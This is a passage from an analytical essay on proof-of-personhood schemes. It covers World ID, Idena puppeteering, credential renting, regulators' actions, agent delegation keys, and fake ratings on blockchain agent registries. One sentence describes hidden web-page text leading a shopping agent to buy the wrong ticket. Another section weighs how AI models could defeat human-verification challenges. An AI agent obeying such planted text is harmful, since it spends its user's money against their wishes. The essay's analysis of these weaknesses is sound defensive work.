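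In *Human Challenge Oracle*, Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose requiring every account to pass a new challenge in each period. Each challenge works only for the account it was issued to and expires within seconds, so operators can't store up answers. An operator with m workers, each able to solve at most t challenges per period, can keep at most m × t accounts active. The work needed to maintain fake accounts therefore rises in proportion to their number and has to be repeated every period.

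A cost that grows in proportion to the number of accounts can still be low. Suppose each account must pass one 15-second test an hour. A worker paid $3 an hour can solve 240 tests in that time, so the hourly cost is 1.25 cents per account, or $12.50 for 1,000 accounts. Testing all the accounts at the same moment, as Idena does, would cut a worker's capacity to one or two accounts, but every honest user would have to be available then.

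Maleki and colleagues gave four kinds of test to 30 people and several vision-language models, which are AI models that accept both images and text.

| Test | People who passed | Average time | Models that passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching distorted images | 92 percent | 6.2 seconds | 12 percent | 18.4 seconds |
| Quick reasoning | 85 percent | 11.8 seconds | 18 percent | 22.1 seconds |
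| Reading a phrase aloud or making a movement | 100 percent | 8.1 seconds | About 0 | Not given |
| Following moving targets | 95 percent | 14.5 seconds | About 0 | Not given |

These results reflect how the researchers connected the models more than what AI can do. They used unmodified standard interfaces, and slow responses caused a significant share of the failures, which a faster model would avoid. The near-zero scores are for tasks that require a voice or a moving pointer, which such interfaces don't supply. An attacker could add a speech generator and software that controls a browser, and browsing agents already click and type on websites on their own. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test custom hardware, specialised software or teams of humans and AI, and that operators of the scheme would have to replace tests as AI improves.

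Repeated attempts make even a weak solver useful. A model that passes 18 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. But allowing only one attempt would drop 15 percent of honest people in each period that used the reasoning test. The volunteers were aged 18 to 45, so older people might fail more often, and some of the tests would exclude people with impaired sight, hearing or movement.

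Making the tests harder would exclude more people without necessarily stopping machines. The spoken test comes closest to checking for something other than mental ability, but software can fake a voice. Timed tests could still slow down bots whose operators won't pay for a good model, but they are a poor basis for deciding who receives money or a vote.

### How many people the schemes reach

World Foundation (2026) announced in July that more than 39 million people had joined its network and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. Only the verified members, about one person in 450 worldwide, have had their irises checked for duplicates. The proportion verified was similar in April 2025, when Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported 26.1 million ID holders, of whom 12.35 million had been to an Orb.

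BrightID, Proof of Humanity and Idena have never approached that scale. India's Aadhaar is the largest register that uses irises to search for duplicates, with 1.4 billion people enrolled according to Daugman. The Indian authorities compared every new enrolment with all the existing ones because people could get extra subsidies with a second identity. But Aadhaar is a national identity programme and was not designed to hide who its users are. Passport schemes could also reach a very large population, since well over a hundred countries issue passports with chips, but not everyone with a suitable passport has enrolled.

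The name of a credential may not show what the issuer checked. World released its app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The app manages three types of proof, and only Proof of Human requires a visit to an Orb. A project that wants one account per person therefore has to ask for Proof of Human, and anyone judging its count of "verified humans" needs to know whether it did.

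## Checking what a personhood proof leaves open

A personhood credential shows that a unique person enrolled, perhaps years ago. Any person or software that has the secret behind it can produce a valid proof, so a site can't tell whether a proof came from the person who enrolled, an AI agent working for them, or a stranger who bought the secret. The Sybil accounts among Binance's identity-checked customers were probably examples of the last case.

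### Selling, renting and seizing credentials

A sale can happen at the moment of enrolment. Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, an essay by a co-founder of Ethereum, explains how somebody could sell a World ID:

1. The buyer installs World's app, which creates a secret and a matching QR code.
2. The seller goes to an Orb and shows it the buyer's code.
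3. The Orb finds a living person whose irises are not yet on record, and approves the code.
4. The buyer can now pass as a unique person at any site that accepts World ID.

The Orb has correctly verified a real person enrolling for the first time. In a rental, the operator borrows the credential for one task, or keeps the secret and pays the person to come back whenever the scheme requires a human. Coercion can follow the same four steps, with a threat in place of the payment. Buterin's examples include a government that makes citizens enrol with a code it controls, and one that hides scanners in passport booths.

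Many reports describe a trade in World IDs, but they offer little evidence, and none shows how many of the 18 million verified IDs are controlled by someone other than the person who enrolled. In 2023, the Chinese outlet Blockbeat described sellers offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than 30 dollars. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that Blockbeat did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. World denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. More recently, EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market in verified accounts had weakened the project's purpose. ElHuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026) reports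 that World had opened internal investigations into a business partner in Thailand and into alleged fraud and bribery.

### Puppeteers on Idena

The best evidence comes from Idena, the ledger that tests everybody with picture puzzles at the same time, because it records where each reward goes. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows Idena from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Participants took the test every one to three weeks and earned tokens for passing. No bots passed the test in that period, and the researchers estimate that even an unusually quick person could manage only two or three accounts.

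As Idena's network grew, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to a single address at the same time. The money then went to exchanges and never came back to the participants. Some modified copies of Idena's software hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted to the Idena team that he ran a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency for taking the test or recruiting others to take it.

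Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. Some participants never had the key to their account, and others had it without understanding what it was for. Of the pools that existed by May 2022, 31 held more than 100 accounts each at some point. All 31 showed signs that the operator had the members' keys, such as accounts in the same pool closing within moments of each other. Transfers between pools suggested that only 23 operators ran the 31. Those 23 controlled about 40 percent of all accounts and 48 percent of the rewards, and the top three alone had about 19 percent of accounts and 24 percent of rewards.

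A group of friends who pool their rewards would leave the same trail, so we can't tell from the ledger what the members had agreed to. The researchers infer that most were puppets because they found almost none of the advertising and complaints they would expect from a real custody business of that size. This is reasonable, but members who earned more than the local wage may have had nothing to complain about. The evidence that a few operators controlled the accounts is much stronger than the evidence that the members didn't understand the deal. One Egyptian operator's video showed children taking the test, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game.

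### When renting pays

An operator profits from a rented credential if

V × (1 − q) > r + m

where V is the reward it collects, q is the chance of losing that reward (because the project rejects the account or the holder takes it back), r is the rent, and m is the cost of finding and managing the holder. The holder should agree if the rent exceeds the value of their time plus whatever they could have earned with the credential themselves. Somebody who has never heard of the scheme puts that second amount at zero, so the rent can fall to about the local wage.

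The median reward on Idena was $14 a round. The protocol locked 20 percent of it in the account, leaving $11.20 to spend. A round took about 15 minutes, and Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median hourly wages of $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. The table leaves out m and q and assumes that the operator pays the local median wage.

| Reward and place | Spendable reward | Rent for 15 minutes | Left for the operator |
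|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward (1.60 dollars), Indonesia | $1.28 | $0.18 | $1.10 |
| Lowest reward, Russia | $1.28 | $0.55 | $0.73 |
| Median reward, Indonesia | $11.20 | $0.18 | $11.02 |
| Median reward, Russia | $11.20 | $0.55 | $10.65 |

Even if the operator paid members ten times the Indonesian wage, it would keep $9.40 of a median reward, but nobody outside the pools knows what members received.

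Buying a credential for a single airdrop is profitable only if the reward exceeds the credential's price. If verified accounts really did cost 30 dollars in 2023, buying one for an airdrop that paid 25 dollars would have lost money. But a bought credential works at every service that accepts it, so ten such airdrops would return 250 dollars on the same purchase. A project that considers only its own reward will underestimate the incentive to buy credentials.

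*The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes judging a personhood scheme by this market price, the number of dollars it takes to forge an identity that the scheme accepts. A project can then compare that price with the rewards it offers. But the price could change quickly once a large reward is at stake, so a figure from a quiet month may be misleading.

Votes are cheaper to capture than rewards. Suppose a proposal to pay a contractor 100,000 dollars would fail by 1,000 votes. The contractor could rent 1,001 credentials at 2 dollars each and pass it for about 2,000 dollars. Each holder gives up little, because a single vote almost never decides the outcome.

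### Defences and what they cost honest users

One defence is to check the person again at the time of use. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that when people verify themselves on a Zoom call, an app compares what their phone camera captures with the encrypted record from the Orb. This should stop a buyer who has only the secret. It won't stop an operator who pays the enrolled person to look at the camera, which is roughly what the pools on Idena did every few weeks.

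The check does raise the rent an operator pays a holder. If it takes a minute and the holder earns 3 dollars an hour, each use costs 5 cents. That would be a serious expense for an operator who acts thousands of times a day but a trivial one for an operator who needs a single vote. The check also takes up honest users' time. They need a working phone with a camera and can't leave an agent to act for them overnight if every action requires their face. Phone cameras are also easier to fool than an Orb. Buterin guessed in 2023 that biometric checks on ordinary devices might hold up for only another year or two.

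Recovery discourages the sale of IDs. If a second scan cancels the old ID and issues a new one, the seller can take back what they sold, so a sensible buyer will pay less. According to The Block, World adopted this rule, changed its sign-up procedure and replaced fixed QR codes with changing ones. The changing codes presumably make it harder for a buyer to send the seller a picture of the code in advance. World acknowledged that its precautions are not a complete safeguard. Recovery works only if the seller knows about the rule and can reach an Orb, and a buyer may threaten anyone who uses it. Buterin points out that recovery also doesn't prevent renting, because the holder has agreed to the arrangement and doesn't want to cancel it.

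Replacing a lost credential can also create a loophole, because the new secret produces new nullifiers. Unless the issuer carries something over from the old ID, someone could collect an airdrop, get scanned again and collect it a second time. The project could refuse credentials issued after the airdrop's announcement, but that would exclude an honest person who lost a phone and needed a new credential after that date.

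Once a sold credential expires, it is worthless unless the buyer can bring the seller back to renew it. Idena accounts that missed or failed a series of rounds lost their status and all the tokens locked in them. This suited operators who kept in touch with their members and was hardest on people with unreliable internet connections. The test now starts at 15:00 UTC, which is 3 or 4 a.m. in New Zealand.

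The locked tokens were themselves a defence against the sale of accounts. Withdrawing them closed the account, so somebody who sold a key could still take the tokens and leave the buyer with nothing. At the median reward, 2.80 dollars went into the lock each round, or 56 dollars after 20 rounds, which made older accounts riskier to buy. Ohlhaver and colleagues credit this with suppressing the trade in accounts. It gave no protection against an operator who had held the key from the start. Any scheme that punishes an account for misuse has a similar flaw, since the deposit may belong to a victim of theft or of a puppeteer.

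Idena also watermarked the puzzles to warn participants whose network they were using. But some participants couldn't read the text or didn't care, and operators could easily replace others, so the pools kept growing.

In March 2021, the network tried to make the pools visible by letting accounts openly join a pool that ran one computer for all of them. Previously, each account had needed its own. Suppose an operator has 100 accounts that each earn 14 dollars a round, pays each member 1 dollar, and spends 2 dollars per computer to keep it running. The operator's profit is 100 × (14 − 1 − 2) = 1,100 dollars under the old rule and 100 × (14 − 1) − 2 = 1,298 dollars under the new one. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22 percent of the network in June 2021 to 61 percent in May 2022.

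But the new rule gave each pool only one vote, so those large pools had about 2.4 percent of the votes. Accounts outside any pool made up 27 percent of the network and had 89 percent of the votes. Operators accepted this because they wanted the rewards. An operator who wanted votes could have kept the accounts separate and paid for the extra computers.

For votes, Buterin considers a system that lets people secretly replace a vote they have already cast. Buyers can then never be sure of getting what they paid for, so a vote is worth less to them. This fails if the buyer has had the voter's key since enrolment. To prevent that, he proposes having four randomly chosen local participants register each newcomer together, so that no buyer can watch or interfere. Every enrolment would take up four people's time, and the process would be hard to organise where few people have joined.

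### The dispute over privacy and pseudonyms

In a 2023 essay, Buterin was fairly sympathetic to World's handling of personal data. Zero-knowledge proofs prevent anyone from linking a person's actions to their iris. However, someone who scans your eye, perhaps secretly, can still check the scan against the database and learn whether you joined. The iris codes may also reveal something about sex, ethnicity or health. He thought this leak was small compared with what street cameras collect, and that the protection was sufficient.

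He was more worried about the Orb's manufacturer. A hidden flaw in the device would let whoever controls it create any number of fake identities, and outsiders cannot verify that every Orb is free of such flaws. He suggested making IDs from different Orbs distinguishable, so that services could reject those from a bad one. Honest people who had enrolled at that Orb would have to enrol again.

By 2025, Vitalik Buterin was concerned about the limit of one identity per person. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* quotes his argument at length. Someone can now keep one account under their own name and another for a subject they don't want their employer to know about. If each site allows only one account per person, they have to use the same account for both or avoid the subject on that site. The proof hides the link between their accounts on different sites, but it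 doesn't let them open a second account on the same site.

A zero-knowledge proof also does not protect people who can be pressured into revealing their secret. A government can order someone to hand it over and use it to calculate their nullifier at every site. Buterin notes that the United States has started to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that an employer could demand something similar. A person with several unconnected identities can disclose one and keep the others private, which is impossible with a single identity.

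Buterin adds that pseudonyms are easy to unmask, because 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population. Writing in a language that one person in 32 uses reveals 5 bits, and posting at hours when only one in 8 posts reveals 3 more. AI makes it easy to collect such clues across many sites. He therefore wants people to be able to start again under a new name after a mistake.

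World's replies mostly concern its own access to the data. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, says that everything is open source and can be audited, and that users don't have to give the company their photo. This answers the fear that the company will build a database of eye scans. It doesn't address the complaints that one account per person is too few and that a state could demand the secret directly from the user.

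The services that use the credential could address part of it by letting each person open up to five accounts, using the counter described earlier. Buterin suggested in 2023 letting people have N accounts for N² dollars, so five accounts would cost 25 dollars and a thousand would cost a million. If each account earned 30 dollars from an airdrop, an operator's profit would be 30N − N², which peaks at 225 dollars with 15 accounts and reaches zero at 30. At a flat price of one dollar per account, a thousand accounts would earn a profit of 29,000 dollars.

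Rental undermines this too, because an operator who rents a thousand people's credentials can buy one account with each at the first-account price of one dollar. The rising price works only if the service can tell that the accounts belong to one person, and renting hides that.

In 2025, Buterin favoured what he calls pluralistic identity, in which no single issuer dominates. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity* describes how one person might use separate identities, based on different sources, to vote in an online organisation, make institutional payments and post under a pseudonym. However, someone with several sources can also appear several times in the same airdrop or vote. Exact equality between participants is incompatible with room for pseudonyms, and better cryptography won't change that. A service could reasonably set a strict limit on identities per person for paying out money and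 a loose one for a discussion forum.

Buterin's warning is about an identity system whose market share approaches 100 percent, whereas World has verified about one person in 450. He accepted in 2023 that having no proof of personhood is also dangerous, because one wealthy person could then pretend to be ten thousand people.

### Regulators' decisions on iris collection

Data-protection authorities can enforce their objections, and several have acted against World. They objected to different parts of the scheme.

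| Place | Objection | Order or latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (Bavaria) | Unprotected storage of iris codes, and their use in later comparisons | Reprimand and order to erase codes, December 2024; World appealed |
| Spain | Risk that planned scans would break data-protection law | Formal warning, February 2026; relaunch postponed |
| Kenya | Tokens induced people to consent | Court order to delete the data, May 2025 |
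| Hong Kong | Collection of face and iris images excessive | Order to stop scanning, 2024 |
| Brazil | Payment undermines free consent | Ban on paying for scans, January 2025 |

Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* also names Colombia, India, Portugal and South Korea among the countries that have investigated or restricted World. Biometric Update reported a shutdown in Thailand in November 2025, followed in January 2026 by news that a money-laundering investigation had come to involve World.

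World could meet the objection raised in Kenya and Brazil by no longer paying people to enrol, although fewer would probably do so. The German decision goes further because it concerns the check for duplicate enrolments. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2024), had been investigating the project since the preparations for its launch in spring 2023. Its decision, BayLDA (2025), reprimands the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text, readable to anyone with access to the database, from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. It also orders the foundation to erase the codes collected through its European company up to 13 December 2024, if it still keeps them for comparison with new enrolments.

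Once World erases a person's code, that person can enrol again without producing a match. World could cancel the old ID at the same time, but after enrolling again the person would have new nullifiers at every site. The right to have one's data erased therefore conflicts with a permanent limit of one credential per person.

The order takes effect one week after the decision becomes final, so an appeal delays it. Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals* reports World's claims that BayLDA judged outdated technology and that World no longer stores iris codes and has deleted the old ones. World now splits each code into fragments held by different computers. A court could still ask whether fragments that jointly reveal a repeat enrolment are data about a person. If they are, the new design would face much the same objection as the old one.

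Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warned Tools for Humanity before World could resume scanning there. The warning (AEPD, 2026) records that the company wrote on 23 January 2026 to describe changes to its Spanish operations. The company was about to relaunch in Barcelona when the warning arrived on 13 February, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026). Such a warning is neither a fine nor a finding that the company has broken the law, but the relaunch was still postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

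Where these decisions have stopped scanning, residents can't enrol in World ID without travelling, which affects any project that relies on it.

### People whom the schemes leave out

Some people can't enrol because they lack what a scheme requires, such as a passport or friends who are already members. Vouching can leave out whole regions that had no members at the start. Nearly all schemes also require a smartphone, and Buterin cited estimates that between 51 and 64 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had one in 2023.

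Orbs are scarcer than phones. There were only a few hundred in 2023, and Buterin doubted that everyone would ever have one within five kilometres. Spain would need at least 6,400 to achieve that, since its area is about 506,000 square kilometres and each Orb would cover about 79. Far fewer could serve most of its city dwellers, but people in the countryside would still have to make a long trip, and repeat it to recover a stolen ID.

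Other people could enrol but refuse to. Some distrust the company, some fear their government, and some don't want a machine to scan their eyes. Refusing is easy while the credential earns a few tokens, but it becomes harder once an employer, a bank or a voting system expects it. Nusca reports that financial firms adopting World ID will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. An employee may find it harder to refuse a scan than a passer-by in a shopping centre would. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that real people should have digital participation rights that don't depend on their identity, including protection against losing those rights through theft or coercion. By that standard, a scheme fails if it turns away a tenth of the population, even if it admits no impostors.

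Excluding people also drives some of them to puppeteers. To earn full rewards, an Idena participant had to keep a computer running, maintain a stable connection, update software and exchange tokens for local money. An operator in Indonesia with more than 1,400 paid accounts told the team that pools attracted people who wanted someone else to do this. Checks that make a credential harder to rent also make it harder for honest people to keep, and some will respond by handing theirs to an operator.

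A project can offer an alternative route, such as a different issuer or an interview, for people who can't or won't use its main scheme, but operators will use it too. If an iris credential costs 30 dollars on the black market and a place through the alternative route costs 5, an operator can forge a participant for 5 dollars. The project could limit the damage by paying smaller rewards through the alternative route, but it would then pay less to honest people who use that route because they live far from an Orb.

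## Linking an agent to someone who answers for it

Detectors have to infer whether a human or an agent is running an account because nobody is obliged to declare it, and a personhood proof doesn't show who is using the credential now. An honest operator can supply the missing information by having the agent identify itself and show on whose authority it acts. A trading partner can then check a signature instead of relying on a detector's estimate. This works only if the operator cooperates, and it helps a fraud victim only if the signature leads to somebody the victim can find.

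### A delegation step by step

Many organisations give an agent the same credentials as a person or another program. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having their own identity, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. An agent that holds its owner's key can do whatever the owner can, and nobody can tell from a signature which of them acted.

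A delegation gives the agent its own key and a signed statement of what it may do with it. Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy train tickets for her:

1. Ana has a private key, and somebody whom sellers trust, such as her bank, has confirmed that it is hers.
2. The agent's software generates a separate key. The agent never receives Ana's.
3. Ana signs a statement that identifies the agent's key and sets limits: train tickets only, at most 60 dollars each and 200 dollars in total, until 30 June. The statement carries a serial number.
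4. To buy a 48-dollar ticket, the agent signs the order with its own key and attaches Ana's statement.
5. The seller checks both signatures, the date, the type of goods, the price and the total spent so far.
6. The seller also checks a public list of cancelled serial numbers. If Ana has revoked the statement, the sale fails.

A thief who steals the agent's key after this purchase can spend at most 152 dollars, only on train tickets, and only until Ana notices or June ends, while a thief with Ana's own key could empty her account.

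The limit on purpose is the hardest to check. A railway can confirm that it is selling a train ticket, but not that Ana wanted to go to that city. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to buy the wrong ticket, all the signatures will still be valid. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that shows what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

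A limit on total spending works only if someone keeps count. An agent limited to 200 dollars could spend that much at each of five sellers if each seller knows only its own sales. An ordinary Ethereum account doesn't prevent this, because its key can authorise any transaction. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, describes newer kinds of account that run code before approving a transaction. The code can enforce spending limits and expiry dates, and all copies of the agent draw on one budget because they share the account. Creating a simple account of this kind used 381,489 units of gas, about 18 times as much as a transfer. A later change to Ethereum also lets owners add code to an existing account.

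An agent can delegate work to other agents, which can delegate it further. Otsuka and colleagues state the usual rule that each delegation may narrow the permission but never widen it. This rule alone doesn't prevent overspending. If Ana's agent may spend 200 dollars and gives two helpers permission to spend 150 each, both permissions are narrower than its own, but together they allow 300. The helpers need either separate limits that add up to no more than 200 or a shared 200-dollar limit that counts what both spend.

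South et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that governance of AI agents should prioritize delegation infrastructure and propose building it on the authentication systems that websites already use. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, the most common of these systems, handles a single delegation well but does not cover chains of delegation.

### Four ways for an agent to identify itself

Ana's delegation is only as useful as the link between her key and her. Existing schemes differ in who vouches for that link, and some don't provide one.

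| Scheme | Who vouches | What it proves | If the agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's AgentKit | World, after an Orb scan | A unique person registered this wallet | It pays the normal price or misses an offer |
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls a web address | The holder of a key published there signed the request | The site decides how to treat it |
| Card networks' agent credentials | The network and the cardholder's bank | The network has admitted the agent and a cardholder has authorised it | It can try to pay as if it were the cardholder |
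| ERC-8004 registry | Nobody; operators register their own agents | An account owns this entry | The ledger processes its transactions anyway |

World launched a beta version of AgentKit in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit lets a person lend their World ID to an agent. According to Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, the person passes the Orb's check once, then registers the agent's wallet address in AgentBook, a contract on World's ledger.

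Exa's *What is AgentKit?* shows how a service can use the register. Exa sells web searches to software. When an agent asks for a search without an account, Exa's server replies with a price and a challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet, and Exa looks the wallet up in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the person behind it. Each person gets 100 free searches a month across all their agents. After that, or if the wallet isn't registered, the agent pays.

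Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports a similar test, a sale of 500 hats limited to one per verified person. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. All 500 hats sold, and nobody got a second one by creating extra agents.

These examples show that AgentKit can cap what one person gets through many agents. It doesn't prove that the person gave the instructions, since anyone with the wallet's key can sign, and people can rent out their credentials. It also doesn't prove that the visitor is an AI agent, because a person or a simple script could answer the challenge. AgentKit doesn't give a victim the person's name, so a service could ban the anonymous number, and with it all the agents that person has registered, but it couldn't send the person a bill or a summons.

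The number also reduces privacy. AgentBook is on a public ledger, so outsiders can presumably make the same lookup as Exa and see which wallets are linked to the same person. This is harmless to someone buying hats, but it can harm someone who needs to keep their pseudonyms separate.

World has reasons to promote the idea. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the company had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up and was opening its protocol to any app. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October the company presented tools for banks that include agent verification.

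Web Bot Auth, a draft standard written by employees of Google and the website security company Cloudflare, identifies an agent by a web address rather than by a person. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the procedure. The agent's provider publishes public keys at that address for others to check the agent's signatures. The agent signs each request and includes the address, so the site can fetch the keys, check the signature, and recognise the same visitor next time. The provider can replace its keys without losing its history, because the address is the identifier.

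A site has to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could visit once under its own address to get its key stored, then sign another request with that key while giving a well-known search company's address. The site would find the key on file and credit the request to the search company, which would have no way of noticing.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anybody authorised the request. The protocol does not prevent an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their software. If a signature covers only the site's name, somebody who copies it can use it for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours.

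Card networks offer the strongest link to a named person. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. In Mastercard's scheme, an approved agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number. In Visa's, an approved agent signs its requests to the merchant, much as it would under Web Bot Auth. The cardholder's bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity, and the cardholder can dispute a payment. But the networks decide which agents to admit, and their credentials don't cover an agent that pays from its own account on a public ledger.

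### What silence means

None of these schemes can force an agent to identify itself. A site that treats unsigned requests as human will let in any agent that doesn't sign. If it instead demands proof from everyone, it burdens the people it wants to serve. A law could require agents to declare themselves, but it would still have to be enforced against operators who ignore it.

When honest agents identify themselves, a detector's flags on the remaining accounts can become less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, the detector flagged 80 of the 100 bots and 45 people, so 64 percent of its flags were right. Suppose 60 of the bots now identify themselves. Of the remaining 940 accounts, only 40 are bots, so the detector flags 32 bots and the same 45 people. Only 42 percent of its flags are now right, although the detector has not changed. The site should therefore raise its threshold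 or respond more gently to a flag once honest agents begin to identify themselves.

### Registering agents on a ledger

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering agents, has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that can link to a file describing the agent, its services and its payment address. The Reputation Registry holds ratings from other accounts. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct.

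Base's *Agent registration*, a guide from the Ethereum-based ledger that the exchange Coinbase launched, gives three reasons to register an agent: other agents can find it, services can check that a request came from it, and it can build up a reputation. The check shows that the request came from the registered agent's key, but not who is responsible for the agent, because the owner is an account with no name attached.

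The token is also transferable, so somebody can buy a well-rated agent and replace its model, instructions and payment address while keeping its entry and ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* shows that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed wallets within about two weeks of launch. Many of these transfers may have been platforms handing agents to their customers. Still, anyone who relies on an agent's record should check whether the current owner earned it.

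The same data show that few operators were behind the early registrations. All 10,000 agents appeared within 7.7 hours on 29 January 2026. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51.4 percent of the agents. Of the 2,144 agents with a link to a file, only 72 had a file that the researcher could retrieve and read.

### The study of three ledgers

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers 173,473 agents registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. The researchers collected every registration and rating, and the files these linked to.

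| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
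| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 agents, or 7 percent, had both a valid file and a service. The study's summary calls these services live, but the count covers services declared in the file, which may not respond. The number of working agents could therefore be lower, or it could be higher if some working agents never filled in their files.

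The number of operators is hard to estimate from the registration figures. On BNB Smart Chain, 49,187 agents, more than a quarter of all registrations in the study, share the most common description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of wallets own 58.5 percent of the agents. But a large owner may be a distributor. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different address.

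The ratings are weaker evidence than the registrations. The contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner or authorised operator, but the owner can open and fund a new account and rate the agent from there. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings came with no proof of payment or record of a task. On Base, 93.8 percent of reviewers had never made the kind of dollar-token transfer that x402 payments use, so they could not have paid any agent that way.

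The scores are also easy to move. The contract can average the ratings for an agent, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with average m, one further rating can bring the average to any target t:

rating needed = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. A cap of 100 would prevent this, but it would not stop someone from submitting many ratings of 100. Raising the average of an agent with n ratings from m to t would then take n × (t − m) / (100 − t) ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 would need five more to reach 90. Half of the agents on each ledger need only one, so the cost in the last row of the table is the fee for a single rating. On Base, one dollar would buy about 370 ratings.

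The study found that among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what someone could gain by faking a score, but even a tiny gain would cover the fee. The study did not test whether customers relied on the scores.

The standard's designers warn that Sybil accounts can distort the plain average, and they expect whoever requests it to name the reviewers to include. This would work for a buyer who already knew some honest reviewers. The designers hoped that systems for rating the reviewers would emerge, but the study found none that met this need.

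The ratings do not share a scale, because reviewers can use the field for anything from a mark out of 100 to an agent's revenue. Of 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. Averaging a mark of 90 with a revenue of 1,600 dollars gives a meaningless 845.

### Could exchange customers look like one operator?

The study flags reviewers as coordinated if the same account first gave them the currency they needed for fees. Indirect links also count, so if A first funded B and B first funded C, both B and C belong to A's group. The researchers ignored funding from contracts but did not exclude the payout wallets of centralized exchanges, which are normally externally owned accounts. Two strangers who withdrew their first ether from the same exchange could therefore end up in one group.

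This could affect many people. If all 618 reviewers on Ethereum were independent and 60 percent had received their first ether from one of five exchange wallets, the rule would wrongly flag about 370 of them. Merging groups across ledgers makes the problem worse, because an exchange may use the same payout address on several ledgers. BNB Smart Chain and Base each have close ties to a large exchange whose customers can withdraw directly to that chain.

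The researchers' detailed examples support some of the results much better than others. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the ledger's total, including 6,295 in a single day. Unrelated customers of an exchange would be very unlikely to do that, so the finding that a small group produced most of the ratings there is solid, even if the funding rule is wrong about other reviewers.

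On Ethereum, the example is nine reviewers who wrote 90 ratings for only three agents, nearly all with a score of 100. They look suspicious too, but are a small part of the roughly 450 reviewers flagged there. On Base, the example is 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one then became inactive. A contract had funded those wallets, so they fall outside the rule that produced the 90.6 percent figure and can't be used to confirm it.

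A group of wallets that does have one operator may also be innocent. Many ratings on Base concern risk and trust scores, and a monitoring company might openly use several wallets to rate thousands of agents. Software would produce all those ratings, but the company would not have deceived anyone about their source.

The percentages could also be too low, because the rule would miss an operator who funded each reviewer from a different exchange. The researchers could test their result by removing known exchange wallets and any funder with very many recipients, as other studies of Sybil accounts have done. If the figure for Base stayed near 90 percent, shared exchange wallets could not be the reason for it.

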